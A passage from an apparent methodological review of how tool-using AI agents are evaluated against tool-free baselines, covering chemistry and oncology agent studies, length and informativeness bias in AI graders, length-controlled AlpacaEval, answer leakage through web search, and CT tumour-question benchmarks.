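The follow-up avoided disputes between graders by using questions with known answers. In *Tooling or Not Tooling?*, Yu, Baker and colleagues (2025) built ChemAgent, an agent with 29 tools, 16 of them new and six improved from ChemCrow. The 2024 preprint, *ChemToolAgent*, uses a different name for the agent. Yu and colleagues ran the agent with GPT-4o and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and compared each version with the same model reasoning step by step without tools.

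The specialised tasks come from a collection with 14 types of problem, and Yu and colleagues drew 50 examples of each. The first four rows below show a selection of these tasks. The other rows show results on exam-style questions, averaged over three runs. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with tools | Claude alone | Claude with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
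| Write a molecule's systematic name | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Predict a reaction's product | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Find ingredients for a target molecule | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| School and college questions (70) | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculations (223) | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level questions (93) | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

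ChemAgent outperformed its underlying model on all 14 specialised tasks but did worse in five of six comparisons on the exam questions. The exception was the Claude-based agent on calculations, where it often used Python. These results fit the ChemCrow test, where GPT-4 without tools did best on problems it could answer from memory.

The gains on specialised tasks come almost entirely from the tools' own predictions. Specialised models that predict reactions without a language model score 78% on products and 42% on ingredients, the same as ChemAgent with GPT-4o. As in the earlier molecule test, the language model mainly has to pick the right program and pass on its answer. That helps someone who can't operate the program, but a chemist who can would gain little accuracy from the agent.

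The losses on exam questions are less certain. A 9.5-point drop on a 70-question test is about seven questions, and Yu and colleagues give no margins of error. They also removed questions that every system answered correctly in early trials, which makes gaps look larger than they would on the full set.

The losses also depend on the instructions. When Yu and colleagues added five worked examples to the prompt, ChemAgent with Claude rose from 70.0% to 82.9% on the school and college questions, while Claude alone with five examples scored 78.6%. ChemAgent with GPT-4o improved to 75.7% but still scored below GPT-4o alone, at 79.0%. Part of the loss therefore came from how the agents used the tools, and better guidance could remove it.

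### Where the improved agent went wrong

A chemist and two doctoral students examined the mistakes that ChemAgent made with GPT-4o. Of 102 errors on specialised tasks, over 99% came from the tools, mostly neural networks that made wrong predictions. Of 64 errors on the school and college questions, over 90% were reasoning errors.

One question asks what remains after one gram of rubidium reacts with one gram of bromine. ChemAgent used Python to calculate the amounts correctly. It then noted that the rubidium needs 0.00585 moles of bromine and that about 0.0063 are available, so some bromine must be left over. But it wrongly concluded that the bromine would run out first.

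A tool can also mislead the model on a simple question. ChemAgent was asked which of four elements has the lowest electron affinity. It searched the web, received "silicon" and repeated it, but the right answer was calcium.

Yu and colleagues suggest that choosing tools and interpreting their output distract the model from the problem itself. This is plausible, but they analysed only the agent's mistakes, and GPT-4o might have made some of the same ones without tools. A later section covers experiments that isolate how much the tool interface itself hurts performance.

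### Results with newer models

Stronger models still benefit greatly from tools on specialised work. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 recent models on 1,078 chemistry tasks, from designing molecules to interpreting laboratory measurements, and used programs to check the results. Every model did better with tools, and the smallest gain was about 0.15 out of 1. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 with tools and 0.239 without.

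Some of that gap comes from the test's design. One group of 50 tasks gives no credit unless the agent runs experiments, and another 20 tasks require files from a simulation. Even if GLM-5.3 scored zero on all 70 without tools, they would account for less than a tenth of its gain. The models without tools also had no access to Python, so the difference isn't due to chemistry software alone.

In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues (2026) found similar gains on 200 questions about water and mineral chemistry, which the agents could answer by running a simulator. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 42.0% to 83.5%, and GPT-5.4 rose from 35.0% with written reasoning to 72.5%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview fell from 40.5% to 23.5% because it often ran out of steps while searching the simulator's output. When it received the output directly, it reached 47.0%.

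Frequent tool calls don't by themselves indicate success. In *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026), models that made almost no tool calls scored near zero on estimating the cost of a reaction's ingredients. But for most of the leading models, failed attempts involved more calls than successful ones, often because the agent kept requesting quotes without choosing a product.

None of these three tests repeats the exam questions on which ChemAgent did worse than a model without tools, so they don't show whether tools still lower newer models' scores on those questions. They do show that models still make reasoning errors. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, a tool reported that a model's preferred molecule had the wrong formula, but the model still ranked it first. Seven of their design problems have no solution, and the correct response is to say so, but the agents submitted a molecule in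 90 of 98 attempts.

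## Graders that prefer longer answers, and how to correct for them

Neither the ECG comparison nor the ChemCrow comparison ruled out that the AI grader partly rewarded length. If one system usually writes longer answers, a length bias favors the same system on most questions, so it doesn't average out. Recent graders differ widely in how much length affects their judgments, and some prefer the shorter answer.

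### How researchers measure the bias

The simplest measure is how often a grader picks the longer of two answers. In *MTalk-Bench*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people and AI graders compare spoken replies in pairs. They then took the share of pairs won by the longer reply and subtracted the share won by the shorter one. The difference was 12.9 percentage points for people, 17.3 for Qwen-Omni-Turbo, 14.2 for GPT-4o Realtime and 4.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Du and colleagues conclude that AI graders have a stronger length bias than people, but only two of the three exceed the human figure, and the margins of error for both overlap with the human one.

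This measure can't separate bias from good judgement, because the longer reply may be better. Using pairs of equal quality avoids this problem. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested AI graders on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every grader favoured the longer one. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, wrote 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, so that an unbiased grader should call a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the grader prefers the longer answer minus the share in which it prefers the shorter. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. Claude's score reflects a margin of only six pairs. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was cut off, and all five graders chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

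Another measure compares a grader's accuracy on two groups of pairs. Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, studied graders that compare answers to questions about images, and defined the bias as follows:

length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is right − accuracy when the shorter answer is right

This measure treats the answer that people preferred as the right one. GPT-4o's length bias was 32.9 points. The measure assumes that comparisons won by the shorter answer are as hard to judge as those won by the longer one. If shorter answers tend to win on details that are difficult to spot, an unbiased grader would also show a gap between the two groups.

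*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used pairs of one correct and one wrong final answer, so its results don't depend on people's preferences. The first two columns below show how often graders chose correctly between a short and a long piece of reasoning. The third applies Zou and colleagues' definition to those figures. In the last column, the grader chose between a correct answer with no reasoning and a wrong answer with full reasoning.

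| Grader | Short reasoning is right (%) | Long reasoning is right (%) | Length bias (points) | Bare answer is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5 | 79.4 | +45.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5 (no extended thinking) | 42.2 | 76.9 | +34.8 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2 | 74.5 | +13.2 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.6 | 52.6 | −8.0 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9 | 40.3 | −36.6 | 3.5 |

GPT-4o has a bias of +32.9 points in one study and −8.0 in the other, although both define bias the same way, and it is close to neutral on Soumik's expanded pairs. The size and direction of the bias therefore depend on the questions and answers as well as on the grader. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a bias below 0.011 for all 21 graders it covers on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, but warns against applying this result to other tasks. Researchers who compare an agent with a baseline therefore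 need to measure the bias on their own answers.

A length bias doesn't always change which system comes out ahead. In *AudioJudge*, the ranking of models stayed almost the same, partly because the bias didn't consistently favour any model. We can't assume the same when comparing two systems if one nearly always writes more.

### Length and informativeness

Graders can also prefer an answer because it seems to tell them more. Zou and colleagues call an answer informative if it adds explanations, facts, context or examples to a minimal reply. In one of their cases, the question asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly explains that the name isn't visible, while the other gives an invented name and claims it is inscribed on a bench. The grader chose the invented name, although the same model answered correctly when asked the question directly.

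To measure this preference, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o label the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image. As a grader, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of pairs where they preferred the other, a gap of 59.0 points. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the gap fell to 44.6 points. Using GPT-4o both to label and to grade the answers may inflate its gap, but three other graders still had gaps of 34 to 40 points on the length-matched pairs.

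The last column of the table fits this pattern. Qwen3-VL-4B prefers short reasoning to long reasoning, yet it almost never chooses a bare correct answer over a wrong one with reasoning. This test is extreme because Chen, Yao and colleagues built it from questions that several strong models had failed, and because most graders had to give a verdict without writing out their reasoning. Still, the same preference could affect tests of tools. An agent that correctly measures a heart rate and replies "72" could lose to a baseline that gives a long explanation for a wrong answer of 90.

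### Scores that reward length without a biased grader

A checklist or completeness score can favour long answers even if the grader marks every item correctly. Suppose each sentence of an answer has a 10% chance of covering any given item on the checklist. An answer of n sentences then covers an average share of

1 − 0.9ⁿ

of the items, which is 41% for five sentences and 65% for ten. Unless the checklist deducts marks for wrong or irrelevant statements, a system can only gain by writing more.

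The higher score is deserved if users want the additional items. But a clinician who asks for a heart rate may not want the rhythm, the intervals and general advice, and a short reply can still lose completeness points for leaving them out. This may have happened to the ECG agents. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) has a similar score for "depth" in answers about cryptocurrency, which covers comprehensiveness and technical detail. Reporting the share of an answer's statements that are correct alongside its completeness would show whether a system covers more by adding correct information or by guessing.

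### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known statistical correction dates from 2024. AlpacaEval tests chat models on 805 instructions. An AI grader based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model, and the tested model's score is its win rate. Models could raise their scores by writing more, so Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted this regression to the grader's verdicts:

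P(win) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ / σ) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with 0 becoming 50%. The three terms inside the brackets are:

- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is the general difference in quality between the tested model m and the baseline b.
- **Length:** Δ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function makes each additional word count for less as the difference grows. The coefficient φ shows how strongly the verdicts follow length.
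- **Instruction:** γₓ describes how difficult instruction x is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b describes how much the comparison between the two models depends on that difficulty.

To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the length term disappears, and they average the remaining probability over all instructions:

corrected win rate = 100 × average of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

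For example, suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61. The predicted chance of winning is then logistic(0.81), or 69%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues asked it for concise answers and 64.3% when they asked for detailed ones. After the correction, the win rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers from anonymous models, also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement is weaker (p = 0.07).

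Several later methods match the lengths of the two answers before grading instead of correcting the verdicts afterwards. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes one of these, a version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca. The AdapAlpaca work also splits a win rate into a part that doesn't depend on length and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains, and attributes most of the advantage of long answers to the second part. Dubois and colleagues' regression can also include other features of an answer, such as lists. Formatting may need correction more than length does, since four of Soumik's five graders strongly preferred answers with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose.

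### Why the correction can mislead in tests of tools

Dubois and colleagues treat length as an unwanted influence on the grader. In a test of tools, though, an agent that has measured a heart rate and two intervals will often write a longer answer than a model that hasn't, because it has more true things to report. Correcting for length therefore removes some of the tools' measured benefit.

Suppose an agent and its baseline answer 100 questions and an unbiased grader compares them. On 50 questions, the tool finds something useful, the agent adds two correct sentences, and it wins 90% of the comparisons. On the other 50, the tool finds nothing, the answers are equally long, and each system wins half the time. The agent's overall win rate is 70%. A regression with only model and length terms would estimate that the agent has no advantage at equal lengths, so its corrected win rate would be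 50%. The correction would remove the tool's entire benefit, even though the grader had no length bias.

Dubois and colleagues encountered the reverse of this problem. A developer could cut a model's poor answers down to a few characters and leave its good ones at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length, and in their test the correction raised such a model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. They added a penalty that keeps φ small, which reduced the figure to 12.2%. The same penalty would preserve part of the tool's benefit in the example above, but the amount would depend on the penalty's strength, not on any evidence about the grader.

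The correction is also unreliable if the agent's answers are always longer by about the same amount. The data then contain no pairs of equal length, so the regression can't separate the effect of answer quality on the grades from the effect of length.

A grader's preference for longer answers can favor either side, because models without tools sometimes write more than agents do. GPT-4's six-step route to Takemoto's catalyst was much longer than ChemCrow's single step, and Gemini may have written longer replies than the ECG agents. Correcting for length would raise the agent's score in such cases, which would be right only if the baseline's additional text was padding.

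A safer approach is to measure the grader's bias separately, with the padding test described for the ECG agents. Researchers could then subtract that bias from the main comparison without removing the credit the grader gave for content.

### Limiting length and grading smaller units

A fixed length limit avoids the need for a statistical correction, but asking a model to keep to it isn't enough. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarise 200 science articles in a tenth of each article's length. The best model got 60% of its first drafts within 10% of the target, and the worst got 7%. The researchers counted the words in each draft, told the model how far off it was, and repeated this until the draft fitted. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons between first drafts and 57% between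 adjusted drafts. After the adjustment, winning summaries were on average only about one word longer than losing ones.

With length controlled, the order of the summaries became the main problem. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the graders contradicted their earlier verdict in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the grader and the prompt layout. Allowing ties and having the grader assess each criterion separately reduced inconsistent verdicts by 44% to 65%.

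A length limit suits a comparison of tools better than the regression does, because the agent can still use its space for a measurement instead of something less useful. The limit has to leave room for a full answer, or it will cut the content that the tools add. It also leaves much of the preference for informative answers in place, as Zou and colleagues' results at equal length show.

Exact-match questions remove length bias completely, but they can't show whether tools improve an explanation or a treatment plan.

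Graders can check the individual claims in longer answers. Eswaran and colleagues had a language model split each of an agent's answers into factual claims and compare them with the outputs of the agent's tools. For GPT-5.2, 66.4% of claims matched an output exactly, 32.0% followed from one or more outputs, and 1.6% had no support. Adding claims to an answer doesn't improve this kind of score unless those claims have support.

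To compare an agent with a tool-free baseline, graders would have to check both systems' claims against the same independent evidence. Under this method, even the baseline's true claims would count as unsupported, because it has no tool outputs. Tool support also doesn't guarantee that a claim is true. In one case, two tools gave different record prices for the same cryptocurrency, $0.195 and $0.1812, and the agent reported one without mentioning the conflict.

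### Giving the grader a reference answer

A reference answer gives the grader something to check besides how convincing a response looks. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with voice agents that had to choose the right tool call in a customer conversation. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the same responses with and without the reference. The table shows the percentage of responses each grader accepted.

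| Agent's model | GPT-5, with reference | GPT-5, without | Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 70.8 | 76.3 | 68.4 | 76.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live | 78.8 | 81.1 | 82.0 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77.1 | 83.4 | 77.7 | 83.9 |

Both graders gave higher scores without the reference, although the average ranking of the models stayed the same. With the reference, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored Google's model 3.2 points higher than GPT-5 did. Without it, the gap grew to 8.1 points, so the reference may also limit graders' favouritism towards models from their own family.

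The stricter score isn't always fairer. In one conversation, a user asked about the capital of Jamaica, and the model correctly answered Kingston. The reference specified a search, so both graders marked the response wrong when given the reference and right without it. In a comparison with a tool-free baseline, graders using such references would fail the baseline on every question where the reference requires a tool call. The reference needs to state the correct answer rather than the steps for finding it.

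Laskar and colleagues didn't measure length bias, but Zou and colleagues did. When they had graders write their own reference before comparing two answers, GPT-4o's length bias fell from 32.9 to 16.9 points. Its overall accuracy also fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.1%, because it rejected correct details that its reference had left out. This is a particular risk for agents, since a tool may well return a true detail that is missing from the reference.

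Zou and colleagues got better results when the grader first corrected the errors in both answers and merged them into one reference. GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 75.8%, and its length bias was 20.3 points. Because the reference includes the corrected details from both answers, a correct addition no longer counts against the system that made it. The grader still has to recognise errors, and in a test of tools it may need verified measurements to do so.

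### Hiding signs of tool use

An agent's answer may contain citations, the names of tools or a record of its tool calls, and these can impress a grader whether or not the content is right. Zou and colleagues cite earlier work in which fabricated citations made AI graders less accurate. Removing these details keeps the grader's attention on the content. Bran and colleagues removed them for the chemists who graded ChemCrow by summarising the output, but they summarised only the agent's output.

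Researchers should therefore process both systems' answers in the same way. A program can delete call records and citation markers, and a language model can rewrite both answers in the same plain format. Someone then has to check that the rewriting hasn't removed facts or corrected mistakes. Researchers can also ask graders to guess which answer came from the agent. If graders guess right much more than half the time, the answers still reveal their source. Precise measurements will sometimes identify the agent's answer, but researchers should keep them.

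Hiding citations removes something users may value, because citations let them check claims. Eswaran and colleagues score citations separately, by the share of claims that have one. This works for comparing agents, and it keeps an answer from getting a higher accuracy score just because it looks well sourced.

### Checking graders against people at each length

An AI grader can agree with people often and still be seriously biased. GPT-4o agreed with people on 66.5% of Zou and colleagues' pairs of answers, but mostly because it favored the more informative answer, which people also preferred in about two-thirds of the pairs. When the researchers included equal numbers of pairs where people preferred the more informative answer and pairs where they preferred the less informative one, the graders' accuracy dropped to around 55%, barely better than guessing.

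Researchers should sort the pairs of answers by whether the agent's answer is much longer than the baseline's, similar in length or much shorter, and have people grade a sample from each group. If the AI grader favours the agent more than people do only when the agent's answer is much longer, length bias is the likely reason. The sample needs enough pairs from every group, including the rarest.

Human graders aren't a neutral standard either. In *MTalk-Bench*, they showed a 12.9-point preference for longer replies. Experts who check whether each statement is correct should be less prone to this bias than people who choose the answer they like better.

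## A cancer-care agent against GPT-4 without its tools or documents

Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, gave GPT-4 a set of medical tools and documents and tested it on 20 simulated cancer patients. Clinicians compared its answers with a list of 109 statements that good answers should contain. The agent covered 87.2% of them, and GPT-4 alone covered 30.3%. This comparison avoids some of the problems with the ECG test because both systems used the same model and people graded the answers. But the agent could use scans, tissue slides, treatment guidelines and the web, while GPT-4 alone apparently had only the text of each case.

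### How the agent works through a case

The patients are fictional, and most have cancers of the digestive system. Each case has a written history, one or two slices from CT or MRI scans and, for many patients, images of tumour tissue. A doctor asks several questions, such as whether the tumour has grown and which treatment should come next.

GPT-4 first decides which tools to call:

- Three classifiers examine the tissue slides. Two predict whether the tumour has a mutation in the genes KRAS or BRAF, and one looks for microsatellite instability, a sign of faulty DNA repair. The results affect which drugs are likely to work.
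- A version of GPT-4 that accepts images writes reports on the scans. Another program, MedSAM, outlines a tumour and so gives its area, and a calculator compares areas from different dates.
- Search tools cover Google, the medical literature and OncoKB, a database that matches cancer mutations with drugs.

For one patient, MedSAM measured liver tumours of 1,315 square units on the earlier scan and 2,809 on the later one. The agent passed both numbers to the calculator and reported that the tumours had grown by a factor of 2.14.

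The system then runs a retrieval step for every patient, whether or not GPT-4 calls it. GPT-4 splits the doctor's request into as many as 12 narrower questions, and a search program finds relevant passages for each in a collection of about 6,800 medical documents. GPT-4 then plans its answer, writes it with citations and checks it against the passages.

### Why completeness is not diagnostic accuracy

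In their abstract, Ferber and colleagues call the rise from 30.3% to 87.2% an improvement in "decision-making accuracy", and the 2026 review *Agentic AI in medicine* repeats the phrase. In the body of the Ferber paper, both percentages are completeness scores. Four clinicians graded each statement, and the majority decided its grade.

The completeness score doesn't penalize errors, and GPT-4 alone would lose a point for replying that it couldn't assess a scan, even though that reply isn't false. Accuracy has to be measured separately, as the share of a system's statements that are correct. The agent made 245 statements, of which the clinicians judged 223 (91.0%) correct, 16 wrong and 6 potentially harmful (see the section on safety). Ferber and colleagues don't report these grades for GPT-4 alone, so their results can't show which system was more accurate.

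Few of the expected statements are diagnoses, since the case usually names the cancer. The team's earlier preprint, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agents for Clinical Decision Making in Oncology* (Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues, 2024), includes the full checklist for 11 patients. For a woman with colorectal cancer, the answer should report that her disease is stable, link her high blood pressure to the drug bevacizumab, propose a way to manage her blood pressure, and suggest drugs that block a protein called EGFR as an alternative. The agent mentioned these drugs but called her a candidate for "continued" treatment with them, although the case mentions only bevacizumab, which has a different target. An answer can earn credit on the checklist for naming the right drug class despite that mistake.

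The checklist can also give broader answers higher scores. For the patient whose tumours doubled in size, no slides were available, and three checklist statements cover what to prescribe under different mutation results. An answer that lists a treatment for every possible result scores better than one that only recommends testing. As the previous section explained, this kind of score favours longer answers even when the grader is unbiased.

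Another weakness is that the investigators knew which system they were grading, as Ferber and colleagues state. Whoever wrote the checklist hadn't seen the systems' answers, but the graders' knowledge could still have influenced borderline decisions, though probably not enough to produce a gap of 57 points.

### What GPT-4 alone received

Ferber and colleagues describe the baseline in one sentence, as GPT-4 with the same settings, no tools or retrieval, and an instruction to reason step by step. They don't say explicitly whether it saw the images, but their set-up strongly suggests that it didn't. The underlying model, `gpt-4-0125-preview`, accepts only text, and even the agent could use scans only by sending them to a separate vision model or to MedSAM.

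GPT-4's answers fit this interpretation. Ferber and colleagues describe cases in which it said it couldn't solve the problem and offered hypothetical advice, or wrongly assumed that the disease had progressed or disappeared. Some case descriptions in the preprint include the scans' file names. A model without the files can tell from these names that there are two scans and when the hospital took them, but not whether the tumour grew.

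A model without images cannot reliably cover much of the checklist. Of the 67 statements in the preprint, about 21 report a finding from a scan or slide, or point out that such a finding conflicts with the case text. A few of these findings also appear in the text. If the final checklist has a similar mix, a model without images could cover at most about 70% of it, unless it guessed or inferred findings from the text. The practical limit is lower, because roughly a dozen other statements recommend treatments that depend on the findings. For one patient, a KRAS mutation on the slide is the reason to stop the drug panitumumab.

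One reference answer depends on the agent's tool being right. A patient's molecular report stated that her tumour had microsatellite instability, but the slide classifier predicted that it didn't. The checklist treats the classifier's prediction as the truth and calls for the answer to mention the conflict, which GPT-4 alone had no way to know about.

### What the gap combines

The agent differs from GPT-4 alone in at least four ways, and any of them could raise its completeness score.

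It had patient data that only the tools could read. This part of the gain may also be larger than it would be in a hospital, because Ferber and colleagues took both the slide classifiers' training data and the test slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. They acknowledge this and expect a working system to use better-validated tools.

The agent could retrieve passages from guidelines. GPT-4 may retain much of the guidelines' content from training, but the checklist includes specific drug combinations, and a retrieved passage makes it easier to name the right one.

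The agent could also search the web and OncoKB. In one case, the doctor asks it to check databases and online sources for drugs that target a mutation. GPT-4 alone can't follow that instruction, even if it knows about the drugs.

Finally, the agent took more steps. Splitting a request into narrower questions and planning the answer could improve coverage even if the agent found no new information.

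Ferber and colleagues ran only the two ends of this range. The following conditions would fill in the middle:

| Missing condition | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| A vision version of GPT-4 that sees the scans and slides | Whether specialised tools are better than showing a general model the images |
| GPT-4 with the tool results pasted into the prompt | The value of the findings |
| GPT-4 with retrieved documents but no tool results | The value of guidelines when the findings are unknown |
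| GPT-4 with both the tool results and the documents pasted in | What the agent's own steps and decisions add |
| The full agent with web search and OncoKB switched off | The value of search |

With F for the tool results, including those from search, and D for the documents, the gap of 56.9 points would split like this:

f(agent) − f(none) = [f(F) − f(none)] + [f(F, D) − f(F)] + [f(agent) − f(F, D)]

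The terms depend on whether researchers add the tool results or the documents first. The agent bases its document searches partly on the tool results, so the guidelines it finds probably help more once it knows that a tumour has a KRAS mutation. Adding the documents first would give them less of the credit, so researchers should report both orders. The next section covers a CT study that varies the supplied measurements in this controlled way.

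### The case for comparing whole systems

Ferber and colleagues describe their baseline as a language model used "in an out-of-the-box manner". Such a baseline is useful because a clinician, like the clinic buying ECG software, chooses between whole systems. The researchers also see practical advantages in combining the model with tools and documents, since a hospital can update the guidelines without retraining the model, replace one tool with an approved medical device and inspect each tool's output. TU Dresden's *AI agents for oncology* (2025) presents the agent as support for clinicians' decisions.

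The result is convincing evidence that GPT-4 can't plan treatment from the case text alone, because it misses most of what oncologists expect. But few clinicians would use it that way. A doctor who consults a chatbot usually has the radiology and pathology reports and can type in that the tumour has grown and carries a KRAS mutation. The realistic alternative to the agent is GPT-4 with those findings in the prompt, which is one of the missing conditions. The agent would be more useful where no report exists yet, as in some of the test cases.

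Ferber and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. They consider GPT-4, which both systems use, unsuitable for real patients under current data-protection rules because it runs on a company's servers.

### 109 statements from 20 patients

The gap is 57 points, plus or minus about 11 if the 109 statements are treated as independent. But the statements come in groups of five or six per patient, and each group depends on the same case, the same images and a single answer. If the agent misreads a slide, it may lose credit for three statements because it reports the wrong mutation, recommends the wrong drug and fails to stop the one that no longer works.

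Patients can also differ in difficulty. In the preprint, the agent covered 63 of 67 statements (94%) for 11 patients. If those cases and grades carried over unchanged into the final paper, it covered only 32 of 42 (76%) for the nine patients added later.

An interval by patient takes this into account. For patient i, let mᵢ be the number of expected statements, aᵢ the number the agent covered and bᵢ the number GPT-4 alone covered. With n patients, the gap D and its standard error SE are:

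D = Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ) / Σmᵢ

SE = √[n / (n − 1) × Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ − D × mᵢ)²] / Σmᵢ

The term inside the second sum measures how far each patient's gain is from the gain expected for that patient's number of statements. For 20 patients, the 95% interval is approximately D ± 2.09 × SE.

The width of the interval depends on how evenly the gain is spread across patients. In the study, the agent covered 62 more of the 109 statements than GPT-4 alone. Suppose 11 patients had five statements each and the other nine had six. If the agent gained three or four statements on every patient, the interval would be 57 ± 3 points. If it gained every statement on 11 patients, two on another and none on the last eight, the interval would be 57 ± 23 points. The agent is clearly ahead either way, but the second result would mean that its benefit is limited to certain kinds of patient.

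Researchers can also use a bootstrap, which is safer with so few patients. A program draws 20 patients at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the statements and both systems' grades for each patient drawn. It recalculates the gap, repeats the process several thousand times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of those gaps.

Neither method makes 20 handmade cases representative of real patients. Ferber and colleagues also created 300 versions to test tool use by varying the patients' age, sex and origin, but these are still based on the same 20 cases. They ran each original case only once, so the grades can't show how much the agent's answers to the same case vary between runs.

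### Answers leaked through web search

An agent with web search may find the test and its answers online. It then gets credit for copying, and its lead over a model without search no longer measures better research or reasoning.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this on medical questions in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch with and without web search, and used a language model to check whether the pages the agent opened contained the answer. The last column below comes from their counts of affected questions.

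| Benchmark | Accuracy, search off (%) | Accuracy, search on (%) | Questions with a leaked answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5 | 87.3 | 24.3 |
| MedQA | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 15.4 | 24.8 | 2.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5 | 40.6 | 0.9 |

On MedXpertQA, leaked answers can explain at most about one of the 12 points that search added, unless the check missed many leaks. They matter much more on MedMCQA, where the agent got about 98% of the questions with leaked answers right. If it would have scored 72.5% on those questions without the leaks, the leaks account for roughly 6 of the 15 points that search added there.

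Wang and colleagues report that contamination raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. They seem to have compared scores on all the questions with scores on those whose search results contained no benchmark-related web address. The difference is weak evidence of copying, because the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty and only three of the 149 questions had a leaked answer.

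Rerunning the affected questions with the source blocked avoids that problem. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) reports that for about 3% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, Perplexity's search agents retrieved copies of the questions with answers from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on the affected questions in their tests fell by about 15%. Blocking one site still leaves copies elsewhere, so researchers should also save every page the agent opens and search it for the wording of the questions.

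A date limit can exclude pages published after the test. It fails when a page has no reliable date, and in oncology it may also remove new trial results that a good answer should use. Private or newly written questions are safer, and so is a fixed document collection that researchers have checked for answers. New questions also reduce the credit a model gets for memorised answers. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a test in which one model, with search switched off, solved 44.5% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a web research benchmark.

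Ferber and colleagues wrote new cases, so exam websites are unlikely to contain them. They ran the preprint's tests in March 2024 and published its cases and checklist online in April. They don't give test dates in their final paper. If they reran those 11 cases after April, the agent could have found the expected statements through Google. Nothing suggests this happened, and a record of the pages the agent opened would show whether it did.

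## Tumour questions on CT scans with exact, automatic and no measurements

Ferber and colleagues tested only the full agent and the model on its own. DeepTumorVQA, a CT test released in May 2026, includes some intermediate conditions. Chen and colleagues, who created it, gave the open model Qwen3.5-9B the same kinds of question with different evidence. The model answered 38.5% correctly from images alone, 48.5% when it could call tools that return exact measurements, and 54.4% when it had the measurements in its prompt but no image.

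### The questions and the tools

The test has 10,000 multiple-choice questions about 991 CT scans of the abdomen. It covers 42 kinds of question, up from 29 in an earlier version, *Are Vision Language Models Ready for Clinical Diagnosis?* (2025). They fall into four types:

- **Recognition** questions ask whether something is present, usually a lesion (an abnormal area such as a tumour or cyst).
- **Measurement** questions ask for a quantity, such as an organ's volume or its average density in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale of how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays.
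- **Visual reasoning** questions ask the model to count, locate or compare, for instance to decide which kidney is larger.
- **Medical reasoning** questions apply a clinical rule to the findings.

Random guessing would score about 50% on recognition and 30% to 35% overall.

Without tools, the model sees five slices through an organ, side by side. The agent gets the same picture and can take up to eight steps. It can call tools that outline an organ or lesion, measure it, and look up clinical criteria in a set of 27 entries. In oracle mode, the measurements come from outlines that radiologists drew. Researchers use oracle tools, which return the true value, to find out how much tools could add at best. In predicted mode, the measurements come from TotalSegmentator, a program that outlines organs automatically. Vision mode offers no measurements, only enlarged crops of the image and the look-up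 tool.

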